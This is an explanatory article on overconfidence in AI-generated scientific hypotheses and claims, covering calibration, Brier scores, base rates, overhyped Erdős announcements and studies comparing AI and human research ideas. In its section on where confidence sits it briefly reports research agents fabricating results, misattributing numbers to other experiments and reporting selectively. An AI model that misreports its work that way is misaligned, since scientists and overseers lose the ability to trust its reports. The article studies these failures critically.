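# Unwarranted Confidence in AI-Generated Hypotheses and Research Claims

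## What makes confidence in a research claim unwarranted

Scientists increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to propose hypotheses, write code, analyse data and draft papers. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A research agent is an LLM that has tools (a web search, a place to run programs, sometimes laboratory equipment) and chooses its own next step over a long stretch of such work. Confidence in what these systems produce is unwarranted when it exceeds what the available evidence supports, no matter who holds it. Whether a claim turns out to be true does not settle whether confidence in it was warranted, because a guess can be right and a careful claim can be wrong.

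In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which Weil has since deleted, as calling the problems "previously unsolved". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, immediately called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom himself knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but people overstated what it had achieved.

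### Four places where confidence sits

Weil's post was a developer's announcement. Confidence can also appear in the probability a model states, the wording of a claim, and the rating a reader gives. These can differ for the same piece of work. A model might give a hypothesis a 60% probability but present it as a finding in an abstract, and a reader who has never seen the data might then give the work the highest rating.

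Confidence stated as a probability is the easiest to test, because after enough questions one can compare it with how often the model was right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that average confidence was 88%, while 79% of answers were correct.

Most papers give no probabilities and instead convey confidence through their verbs and the qualifications they omit, as when they state that a method improves accuracy or that a gene regulates a response. Human authors overclaim too. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a system for comparing a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, starts from the observation that overstated claims are seldom plainly false but go further than the evidence does. Research agents may also report a result that no experiment produced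 (fabrication) or report a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run (misattribution). For example, an agent might measure an accuracy of 84% on one dataset and report it for another, and readers could not detect the error from the prose alone. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) also points to two case studies in which agents seem to have reported results selectively rather than invented them.

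A reader's rating is an opinion about someone else's claim. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers judged hypotheses related to their own papers, some rephrased from the paper and some proposed by AI. They separately judged each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The separation matters because an idea can seem novel to a reader who has not seen the article that already contains it, and a feasible experiment can test a hypothesis with almost no chance of being true.

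Announcements reach people who will never open the paper, often before anyone outside the company has had time to check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. The withdrawals don't establish whether the overall error rate is high or low, since hardly anyone could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

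### Conclusions without an answer key

A factual answer can usually be looked up, as when a chemist checks a model's boiling point for ethanol in a handbook. A new conclusion is in no handbook, so someone has to run the experiment or go through the proof line by line. Whether the conclusion is new needs a separate check, because even a close reading of a proof doesn't show whether someone else got there first. On Christmas morning 2025, a student, Kevin Barreto, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős Problem 333 and presented it as the first Erdős problem that an LLM had resolved by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question.

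Asking experts whether they agree with a claim works well when the claim falls within what they already know. If it goes beyond their knowledge, they can judge only whether it seems plausible. If it contradicts what they believe, they will disagree with it even if it is a discovery. Mathematicians generally believed a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946, known as the unit distance problem. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Anyone grading that result by its agreement with expert opinion would have marked it wrong. Experts were still indispensable for checking the proof, and nine mathematicians commented on its correctness in a companion paper. Their judgment was useful because they examined the argument instead of relying on their earlier belief about the answer.

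Empirical fields have no proofs of this kind, so a checker has to compare a claim against a null model, which describes what the data would look like if only chance or some generic pattern were at work. *When AI Does Science* (2025) did this for three radiation biology hypotheses from Kosmos, an autonomous "AI scientist". Kosmos had presented a correlation between the cell's DNA damage response and the protein p53 as an interesting discovery, but it was indistinguishable from noise when compared against the null model. A twelve-gene signature had a modest effect and missed the audit's threshold. A link to the gene CDO1, which was far from obvious, held up. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the audit shows that the same system could produce a good hypothesis and a bad one with no reliable sign of which was which before the test.

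How much of a research claim a reviewer can check depends on the code, data, logs and result files that the research leaves behind. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 working systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable) or the execution traces. Without a trace, a reviewer who has the code can see what an agent could have run but not what it did run.

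Reading all this takes time, so developers often pass the job to an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade ideas, papers or other outputs. A judge is fast and cheap, but its grade is still an opinion, and sometimes a poor one. Ding and colleagues recount that the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow found GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes when it acted as its own evaluator. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the limit is one of principle, because information about the world enters a study through the primary data. A better figure, smoother prose or a grade from a model given only the manuscript can preserve that information or lose some of it, but cannot add any. A judge can still help by noticing a contradiction that a tired reader missed, but to add evidence it would have to check something outside the manuscript,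 for instance by rerunning the code.

In blind review, the reviewer does not know who or what produced the work. This keeps both enthusiasm for AI and distrust of it from influencing the verdict, but it gives the reviewer no additional evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for genuine ones. The reviewers could judge whether a text looked like science, but they had no way to check whether it described a real study.

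### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. Of all the hypotheses to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% should hold. The usual way to put a number on forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised for weather forecasters. In its common form, for statements that are either true or false, it is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

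$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability stated for statement $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the error for both outcomes, so its scale runs from 0 to 2 and every figure below would double.)

Suppose a model gives each of ten hypotheses a 90% chance, and six turn out true. Each true one adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the total and each false one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is $6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81 = 3.30$, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.33. Lower scores are better. Because the errors are squared, the four confident misses account for 3.24 of the 3.30. If the model had said 60% every time, the total would have been $6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36 = 2.40$ and the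 score 0.24. Even saying 50% every time would have scored better than 90%, at 0.25. The gap of 0.09 between 0.33 and 0.24 is the square of 0.3, the amount by which 90% exceeded the true frequency. Brier warned that forecasters can't beat the score by stating only certainties that their skill doesn't justify.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A model that assigns 60% to each of these ten hypotheses is perfectly calibrated on them, but its forecasts don't help a scientist choose which to test. A model that assigned 90% to the six true hypotheses and 10% to the four false ones would have a Brier score of 0.01. Small samples also need care. If the hypotheses are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, six or fewer of ten will be true only about 1.3% of the time, so six true hypotheses out of ten rated at 90% is decent evidence of overconfidence. A smaller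 gap, such as 80% stated and 70% true, would take far more than ten cases to establish.

Computing the score also requires knowing which six hypotheses were true, and in research that knowledge usually comes from experiments that sometimes give wrong results.

### Why cheap hypotheses need stronger tests

How much a positive experiment should convince anyone depends on three quantities. Power is the chance that the test detects an effect that is really there. The false-positive rate is the chance that it reports an effect where there is none. The base rate is the share of true hypotheses among those tested. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them most simply in odds:

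$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{positive})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

With 80% power and 5% false positives, both conventional values, the last factor is 16. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16 whatever they were before, and so the answer depends heavily on where they began. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, does the sum by counting cases, which is easier to follow. For 10,000 hypotheses it comes out like this:

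| True hypotheses among those tested | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The test is the same in every row, but the last row includes so many false hypotheses that the 5% of them that pass the test far outnumber the 80 real discoveries.

Ioannidis (2005) concluded in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that findings are less likely to be true in fields that test many relationships with little prior selection. AI-generated hypotheses raise the same worry. A scientist who can run only one experiment a year has to choose it carefully. A system that writes a thousand hypotheses overnight removes that pressure, and unless another filter replaces it, the base rate of true hypotheses may well fall. But if the model's thousandth idea were as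 good as a scientist's best, the share of true positives would stay the same.

Ioannidis also allowed for bias, where researchers report analyses as positive that should have come out negative. If they do this with one in ten of the analyses that should be negative, his formula cuts the 64% in the table to 39% and the 14% to about 5%. This correction matters for agents because they can try many analyses with very little effort and report the best.

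To bring the one-in-a-hundred case up to 64%, a positive result would have to multiply the odds by 176 instead of 16, which at the same power requires a false-positive rate below half a percent. Repeating the experiment also helps, and Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made the general case for it in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Of the 80 true and 495 false positives in the last row, about 64 true and 25 false ones would pass a second independent test of the same quality, so 72% of the remaining positives would be true. The two tests together would miss 36 of the original 100 true hypotheses.

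Filtering hypotheses before running experiments also helps. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a benchmark for judging whether claims in materials science are feasible, considers a hypothetical generator whose ideas are true 1% of the time. Filtering with one of the models it tested would cut the number of experiments by about 80% and keep 60% of the true hypotheses. That would triple the base rate to 3%. Under the conditions above, about a third of positive results would then be true, so most would still be false.

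Mathematics is the opposite extreme, with a low base rate and a very strict test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other systems solved none. An answer counted only if it passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Despite the low success rate, readers can trust the answers that passed, provided the formal statement matches the problem Erdős had in mind.

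Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but found Ioannidis's proof partly circular, because his base-rate model lets no study, however good, provide more than modest evidence. The calculation above has a related weakness, since it treats a result that barely clears the threshold like one that clears it by a wide margin. Nobody knows the base rate for the hypotheses that AI systems produce across science. The calculation is reliable about direction and about how much the answer depends on the base rate, but it cannot give a percentage for any particular AI discovery.

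When an AI system's solutions are announced, outsiders rarely learn how many problems it attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A reader of an AI research claim therefore has four questions to ask. First, did the authors claim that the result is true, that it is new, or that a machine found it unaided? Second, what evidence did they have, and did they release it? Third, who checked the claim, and did that person or program see anything beyond the manuscript? Fourth, what did the check find about the original claim, which may be much broader than the one that survives?

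## AI and human research ideas, rated before and after the experiments

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared ratings of research ideas from before and after the ideas were tested. In their first study, experts rated proposals from an LLM and from human researchers. In their second, other researchers spent about 100 hours on each of 43 proposals, running the experiments, and a new panel rated the results. The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas before the experiments, but not afterward.

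### Rating the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. They limited the study to new ways of prompting language models because such projects need little computing power and a single person can finish one within a few months. The proposals covered seven topics, including coding, factual accuracy and social bias.

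The researchers generated ideas with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. The researchers listed the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt and instructed it to avoid repetition, but it still repeated itself. After they discarded every idea whose text closely resembled an earlier one, only about 200 of the 4,000 were left.

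The agent then had to pick the best of these. LLMs were poorly calibrated at predicting a paper's review score, but they did better at choosing between two papers. Given one accepted and one rejected submission to a machine learning conference, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The researchers therefore ran a five-round Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar records and awards a point for each win. The top proposals entered the study. Si also selected 49 proposals from the same pool as a separate group, and only 17 of them matched the agent's picks.

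The human ideas came from 49 NLP researchers, who each wrote one proposal within ten days. Each received $300, and the five best proposals earned a $1,000 bonus. The researchers spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared AI ideas selected as the best with fairly ordinary ideas from experts. An LLM rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test, expert judges correctly identified whether an idea came from an AI or a human only half the time, no better than guessing.

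A panel of 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews and scored each proposal from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point.

On feasibility, however, AI ideas scored lower than human ones, at 6.34 against 6.61. In their abstract the researchers call the AI ideas "slightly weaker on feasibility", but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The p-value was 1.00 after correction for the number of comparisons, and even the lowest p-value from the three tests was 0.36. The study also doesn't show that the two were equally feasible.

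Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split them into two halves, which agreed on which ideas belonged at the top and which at the bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reviewer's overall score had a correlation of 0.73 with their novelty score but only 0.10 with their feasibility score, so reviewers rewarded ideas for seeming new and gave almost no weight to whether anyone could carry them out.

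### Carrying out the ideas

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers, 43 of whom finished. Each named preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether it came from a person or an LLM. They had three months to run the experiments and submit their code and a four-page paper. They carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Then 58 experts with access to both the papers and the code wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project. Because human researchers had written up every project, a polished AI writing style could no longer sway the reviewers.

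The table gives the average scores before and after execution, on the same scale of 1 to 10. (The changes come from unrounded scores.)

| Measure | AI before | AI after | AI change | Human before | Human after | Human change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | -1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | -0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | -1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | -1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | -0.05 |
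| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | -1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | -0.63 |

Scores for AI ideas fell further than those for human ideas on all four measures, and all four differences were significant, with corrected p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63, which suggests that the second panel was somewhat stricter or that reviewers rate a finished short paper lower than a plan. The AI ideas' overall score fell by about 1.35 points more than that, which a stricter panel alone would not explain.

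After execution the AI ideas scored below the human ideas on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted each of the 43 projects once. The smallest p-value was 0.175. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human lead significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. But the four or five reviews of one project aren't independent, because if a method fails, all of its reviewers see the same failure. The tests on separate reviews were also one-sided, meaning that they looked only for lower AI scores. A one-sided test on projects would halve the 0.175 to about 0.09, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

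Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their scores after execution, but they report that they lacked the statistical power to confirm it. Their significant result comes from comparing each idea's scores before and after execution, which controls for the large differences in quality between ideas. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first panel overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but it does not establish which group of ideas was better in the end.

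The study could not show that a 2024 model's ideas were worse than those of experts after 100 hours of work on each, which could be read in the AI's favour. Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replies that the human projects set a low standard. The average human project scored 4.0 overall, which the review form defines as "Ok but not good enough, rejection for major AI conferences". Thane also doubts that researchers with a brilliant idea would have given it to a study for $300 when they could have pursued it themselves.

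Within each group, the ratings given before execution barely predicted the ratings given after it. Among AI ideas, the correlation between the two was -0.02 for novelty, -0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and -0.09 overall. Among human ideas, it ranged from -0.08 to 0.21. The -0.32 is too weak to show that the more exciting AI proposals turned out worse, because with 24 ideas a correlation must reach about 0.40 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance.

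Ideas may still have a lasting quality despite the weak correlations, because both sets of scores were noisy and noise lowers a correlation. If half the variation in each panel's scores were error, two panels judging exactly the same quality would show a correlation of only 0.5. The observed correlations are lower than that, though samples this small leave a wide margin of error. The first panel's scores would have been little help in deciding which of the 24 AI ideas to fund.

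### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Many of the reviewers who rated the proposals acknowledged that they were guessing. One wrote that the value of an AI idea for reducing social bias in language models depended entirely on the experimental results, and that it would be a solid paper for any conference if the experiments succeeded. The finished project received an average overall score of 4.0. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result.

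The second panel could see the experimental results. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that nearly all reviewers considered empirical performance, often as the main reason for their score. One reviewer marked down the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did not do markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. On the form for finished projects, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements in some settings, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method is mostly on par with existing ones. The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from an expected 6.0 to an observed 4.1.

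Reviewers also criticized the experiments for faults that had been present, in outline, in the original plans. They complained that one AI project used different metrics from earlier work, that another included comparisons with only the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed a lot of computing time. The first panel had rarely discussed the details of the experiments. A careful reader might have spotted a missing comparison in the plan, but reviewers are apparently much better at noticing it when they have a results table to interpret.

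Feasibility mattered more than the first study had suggested. The AI proposals often called for large evaluations with experts or native speakers, which the executors could not afford. The first panel gave one such idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", much of its excitement score for a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The executor used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer named the lack of human evaluation as a weakness.

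### Other explanations for the drop

The executors' changes to the AI ideas do not seem to explain the drop in those ideas' scores. Executors could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method, and they had to report every change. They made an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea. In six AI projects, the executor replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation, as in the example above. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the average drop in effectiveness scores for AI ideas increased slightly, from 1.88 to 1.92 points.

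Some other changes repaired flaws in the proposals. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on speaker information that its chosen datasets lack. Thane argues that such repairs take good research judgment and so favoured the AI, because human authors would probably have fixed their own plans once they started work, whereas the LLM might not have. If so, the AI ideas would have done even worse without these repairs.

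The difference in hours is harder to dismiss. Executors spent an average of 93.7 hours on each AI idea and 112.6 on each human idea, so the AI ideas got 17% less work. But reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original plan (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and equally for code quality (3.58 out of 5). The executors of AI ideas also said they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers did rate the AI projects as less sound (4.73 against 5.38), which could come from weaker plans or from less careful work. Poor results might also have caused the shorter hours, since executors have less reason to keep working on a method that plainly isn't working. A study that fixed the number of hours could settle this.

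With only 43 projects, chance may also explain part of the drop in the AI ideas' ratings. The AI ideas that people carried out happened to have higher initial ratings than the first study's AI ideas as a whole, with 6.0 for expected effectiveness compared with about 5.5 for the full groups. If the drop is measured from the full groups' averages instead, as a rough correction, effectiveness falls by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones, so the contrast is smaller but remains. The 23 people who dropped out are a smaller concern, since one left because the assigned idea was too vague and the others gave personal reasons.

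The choice of topic limits how far the result generalizes. New prompting methods can be tested quickly, and the tests show clearly whether they beat existing methods. Si and colleagues warn that the finding might not hold for ideas that require large-scale data collection or complex modelling, or for fields outside AI research.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also two years old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. A later project from the same group gives some reason to think that newer models have the same problem. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code and runs the experiments, for two problems in training language models. They write that current LLMs often generate "plausible-looking but ineffective ideas". When they used the experimental results as a reward for further training, the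 average idea improved but the best ideas did not, because the models settled on simple proposals that reliably worked. The project had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the gap between AI and human ideas has narrowed.

### Picking the best of 4,000 with a noisy judge

The two groups of ideas were also selected differently before they reached the first panel. Each human author submitted one idea, while the AI's entries had won a tournament. Choosing the top scorer from a large pool favours good ideas but also ones the judge has overrated, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

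The following illustration uses invented scores. Suppose a judge rates 4,000 ideas, and the scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance reflects real quality and the other half is error, and both follow a bell curve. The highest of 4,000 such scores will typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, which makes it 8.6. How much of this lead is real depends on the share of the variance that reflects quality:

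$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in quality and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves the same relation for a model that repeatedly picks its best-scoring modification. In the illustration the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead is due to error and its expected quality is 6.8. A second judge with independent errors would also give it 6.8 on average, so the score would drop by 1.8 points without any experiment or change to the idea.

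Picking the winner is still sensible, because its expected true score of 6.8 is far better than the average of 5, but that doesn't justify believing its measured score of 8.6. If the pool holds only 200 different ideas, as the Stanford pool did, the winner's measured lead over the average is about 2.7 standard deviations, and half of that is still error.

An error share of one half is plausible. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that 50% of the variation in reviewers' quality scores at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, was subjective. In 2021 the conference had two committees review the same papers, and the organisers concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that a rerun would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Those reviewers read complete papers,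 whereas the Stanford ranker was given only proposals, and on the ideas in the study it agreed with the human experts 53.3% of the time, where chance would be 50%. If only a tenth of the variance in its scores reflected quality, the top-ranked idea of the 4,000 would have an expected quality of 5.4.

These numbers don't translate directly into the Stanford drops, because the reviewers scored the ideas afresh after the ranker chose them. Selection inflated the reviewers' scores only to the extent that the reviewers shared the ranker's errors. If their errors were unrelated, the drop after execution needs some other cause. They probably shared some errors, because both read the same kind of text, and a promised study with native speakers can raise a model's score as well as a person's. If half of the error variance in the illustration is shared, the reviewers would rate the winning idea at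 about 7.7 before the experiments and 6.8 after them.

Nobody measured how large the shared part was in the Stanford study. The ranker agreed poorly with the reviewers, which suggests that it was small. But that comparison mixed human ideas with AI ideas that had already been selected, which makes agreement harder to detect. Selection may therefore explain part of the drop, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

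Judges that see only the text of an idea can also err consistently in one direction. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing a version that had been carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. Reading only the final text, the judge preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up literature did not prevent this. The untested version might sometimes have been the better idea, but the judge had no results to show that.

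*HindSight* (2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings of ideas with a score for future impact, based on whether each idea matched later papers. For one idea generator, the ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower impact scores, with a rank correlation of -0.29. For a simpler generator, the correlation was -0.14, which was not significant. Matching later papers is an imperfect measure, since an idea ahead of its field might match nothing for years. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), active researchers made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of AI ideas. The 14 models tested as judges disagreed with the researchers most on feasibility, which is also where the Stanford proposals had promised too much.

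### Comparisons from 2026

A more recent study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), compared AI ideas with published research on a much larger scale, but did not carry the ideas out. It examined the kinds of ideas models produce, not their quality. The researchers took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications* and identified, for each one, four to eight earlier papers that it seemed to build on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each model to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified all the ideas, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and largely agreed with them.

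The models proposed combining existing work far more often than human researchers did. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of their ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas, and 22.5% to 38.7% proposed merging or unifying existing methods, compared with 5.1%. Human researchers more often proposed replacing one faulty component or separating two things that others had confused. Turning on extended reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised its share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%.

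This may help explain the high novelty ratings of 2024. An idea that links two lines of research can look original to someone who sees only one such idea, and each Stanford reviewer read between two and seven ideas. Someone who read several hundred would probably recognise the pattern. This explanation is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues collected no novelty ratings. An idea that links two lines of research can also be a good one.

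Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined quality in *IdeaTaste*. They gave LLM agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The ideas in the AI proposals matched those in the human papers about 18% as often as the human papers' ideas matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same approach. A proposal without a human counterpart could still be a good idea that everyone else had missed.

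Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents blind, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | AI proposals | 2026 papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 58.2 | 62.5 | -4.3 |
| Contribution | 45.3 | 54.0 | -8.7 |
| Soundness | 38.5 | 49.8 | -11.3 |
| Feasibility | 63.8 | 75.4 | -11.6 |
| Expected success | 50.4 | 70.7 | -20.3 |
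| Overall rating | 38.5 | 49.5 | -10.9 |

The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals without a human counterpart did worst, trailing by 26 points in expected success, compared with 15 for the others. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Results varied widely between models. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

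These reviewers seem more sceptical than the Stanford panel, but the two groups compared AI ideas with different kinds of human ideas. In 2024 the Stanford panel expected AI ideas to be slightly more effective than human ones (5.47 against 5.13, not a significant difference). The human researchers in that study had ten days to produce an untested idea, whereas the 2026 papers describe ideas that someone had already pursued to publication. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. An untested proposal from a human researcher might also look weak next to a published paper, but Zhong and colleagues did not include any such proposals.

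The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers. If they distrusted anything that looked AI-generated, this would have lowered the AI scores for reasons unrelated to the ideas. Most of the six models were smaller or cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the averages may understate what the strongest models can do. Expected success is also a forecast based on reading, like the Stanford reviewers' ratings of effectiveness before anyone ran the experiments.

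## Hypotheses rated by 6,749 scientists

The Stanford studies covered one area of computer science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the University of Chicago, asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses about questions the scientists had studied in their own papers. They originally titled the study *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* and have since renamed it *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. Nobody tested the hypotheses afterwards, so the ratings don't measure how often the hypotheses are right.

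### How the survey worked

The researchers collected 121,640 preprints from after 2023, which are papers posted online before peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, the largest server for computing and mathematics, partly because few papers there test hypotheses in the classical sense and partly because language models have already trained on much of it.

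For each preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses and, separately, the scientific puzzle with its factual background. In one example, the background is that some lenders give small loans to groups whose members are all liable if one defaults, and the puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual ones. Neither includes the authors' answer, which is that members watch and pressure one another. To prevent leaks, the researchers discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too similar to the authors' hypothesis. Their similarity threshold caught 95% of hypotheses that they had deliberately reworded.

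Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, and two were agents that search the web. All date from 2025 or earlier, and none came from Anthropic. Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible. The authors scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They then said how likely they were to study it for a new paper, a measure Bao and colleagues call adoption.

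Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 got far enough to supply the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI, and weighting the data to correct for small differences barely changed the results. Attitudes to AI are harder to correct for because nobody knows the attitudes of the people who ignored the invitation. The researchers mention that some recipients sent inappropriate messages about AI and others sent praise.

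The survey's wording could also have lowered the scores. Each question stated that the hypothesis came from AI, and the introduction warned that some hypotheses might be "intentionally weak". Average ratings fell around the middle of the scale, but the scientists rated no hypotheses by other people for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones.

The survey defined "probability" as how believable a hypothesis sounds, and added that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". By that definition, a surprising hypothesis gets a low score even if it is true.

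### What the authors preferred

Bao and colleagues examined what made authors want to pursue an idea by comparing each rating with the same author's average, so that differences in how generously authors rated would not skew the results. One extra point of probability raised the adoption score by 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would therefore need to gain about two and a half points of novelty to offset the loss of one point of probability.

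The Stanford reviewers seem to have had the opposite preference, since their overall scores closely followed novelty. But they were judging other people's proposals, while the Chicago authors were deciding what to do with their own time. The preference for safe ideas was somewhat stronger in biology and medicine (0.33 per point of probability) than in social science (0.27), and the researchers suggest that this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences.

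Authors also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. Texts that mean nearly the same thing get a similarity score close to 1. If a hypothesis was 0.1 more similar to the author's own, the author rated it about 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel. Its adoption score was also 0.13 higher than those three ratings would predict.

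Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it could partly reflect knowledge. The authors had already studied the question, and their data had often supported their own hypothesis, so an AI hypothesis close to it may have been more likely to be true. The extra 0.13 is harder to explain this way, because the calculation already accounts for the probability rating. Even so, a laboratory that has the right cell lines or survey data has practical reasons to stay near its earlier work. Separating knowledge from bias would require testing some of the hypotheses. Until then, a low rating is weak evidence against an AI idea that contradicts the author's, since a biased author and a well-informed one would both rate it low.

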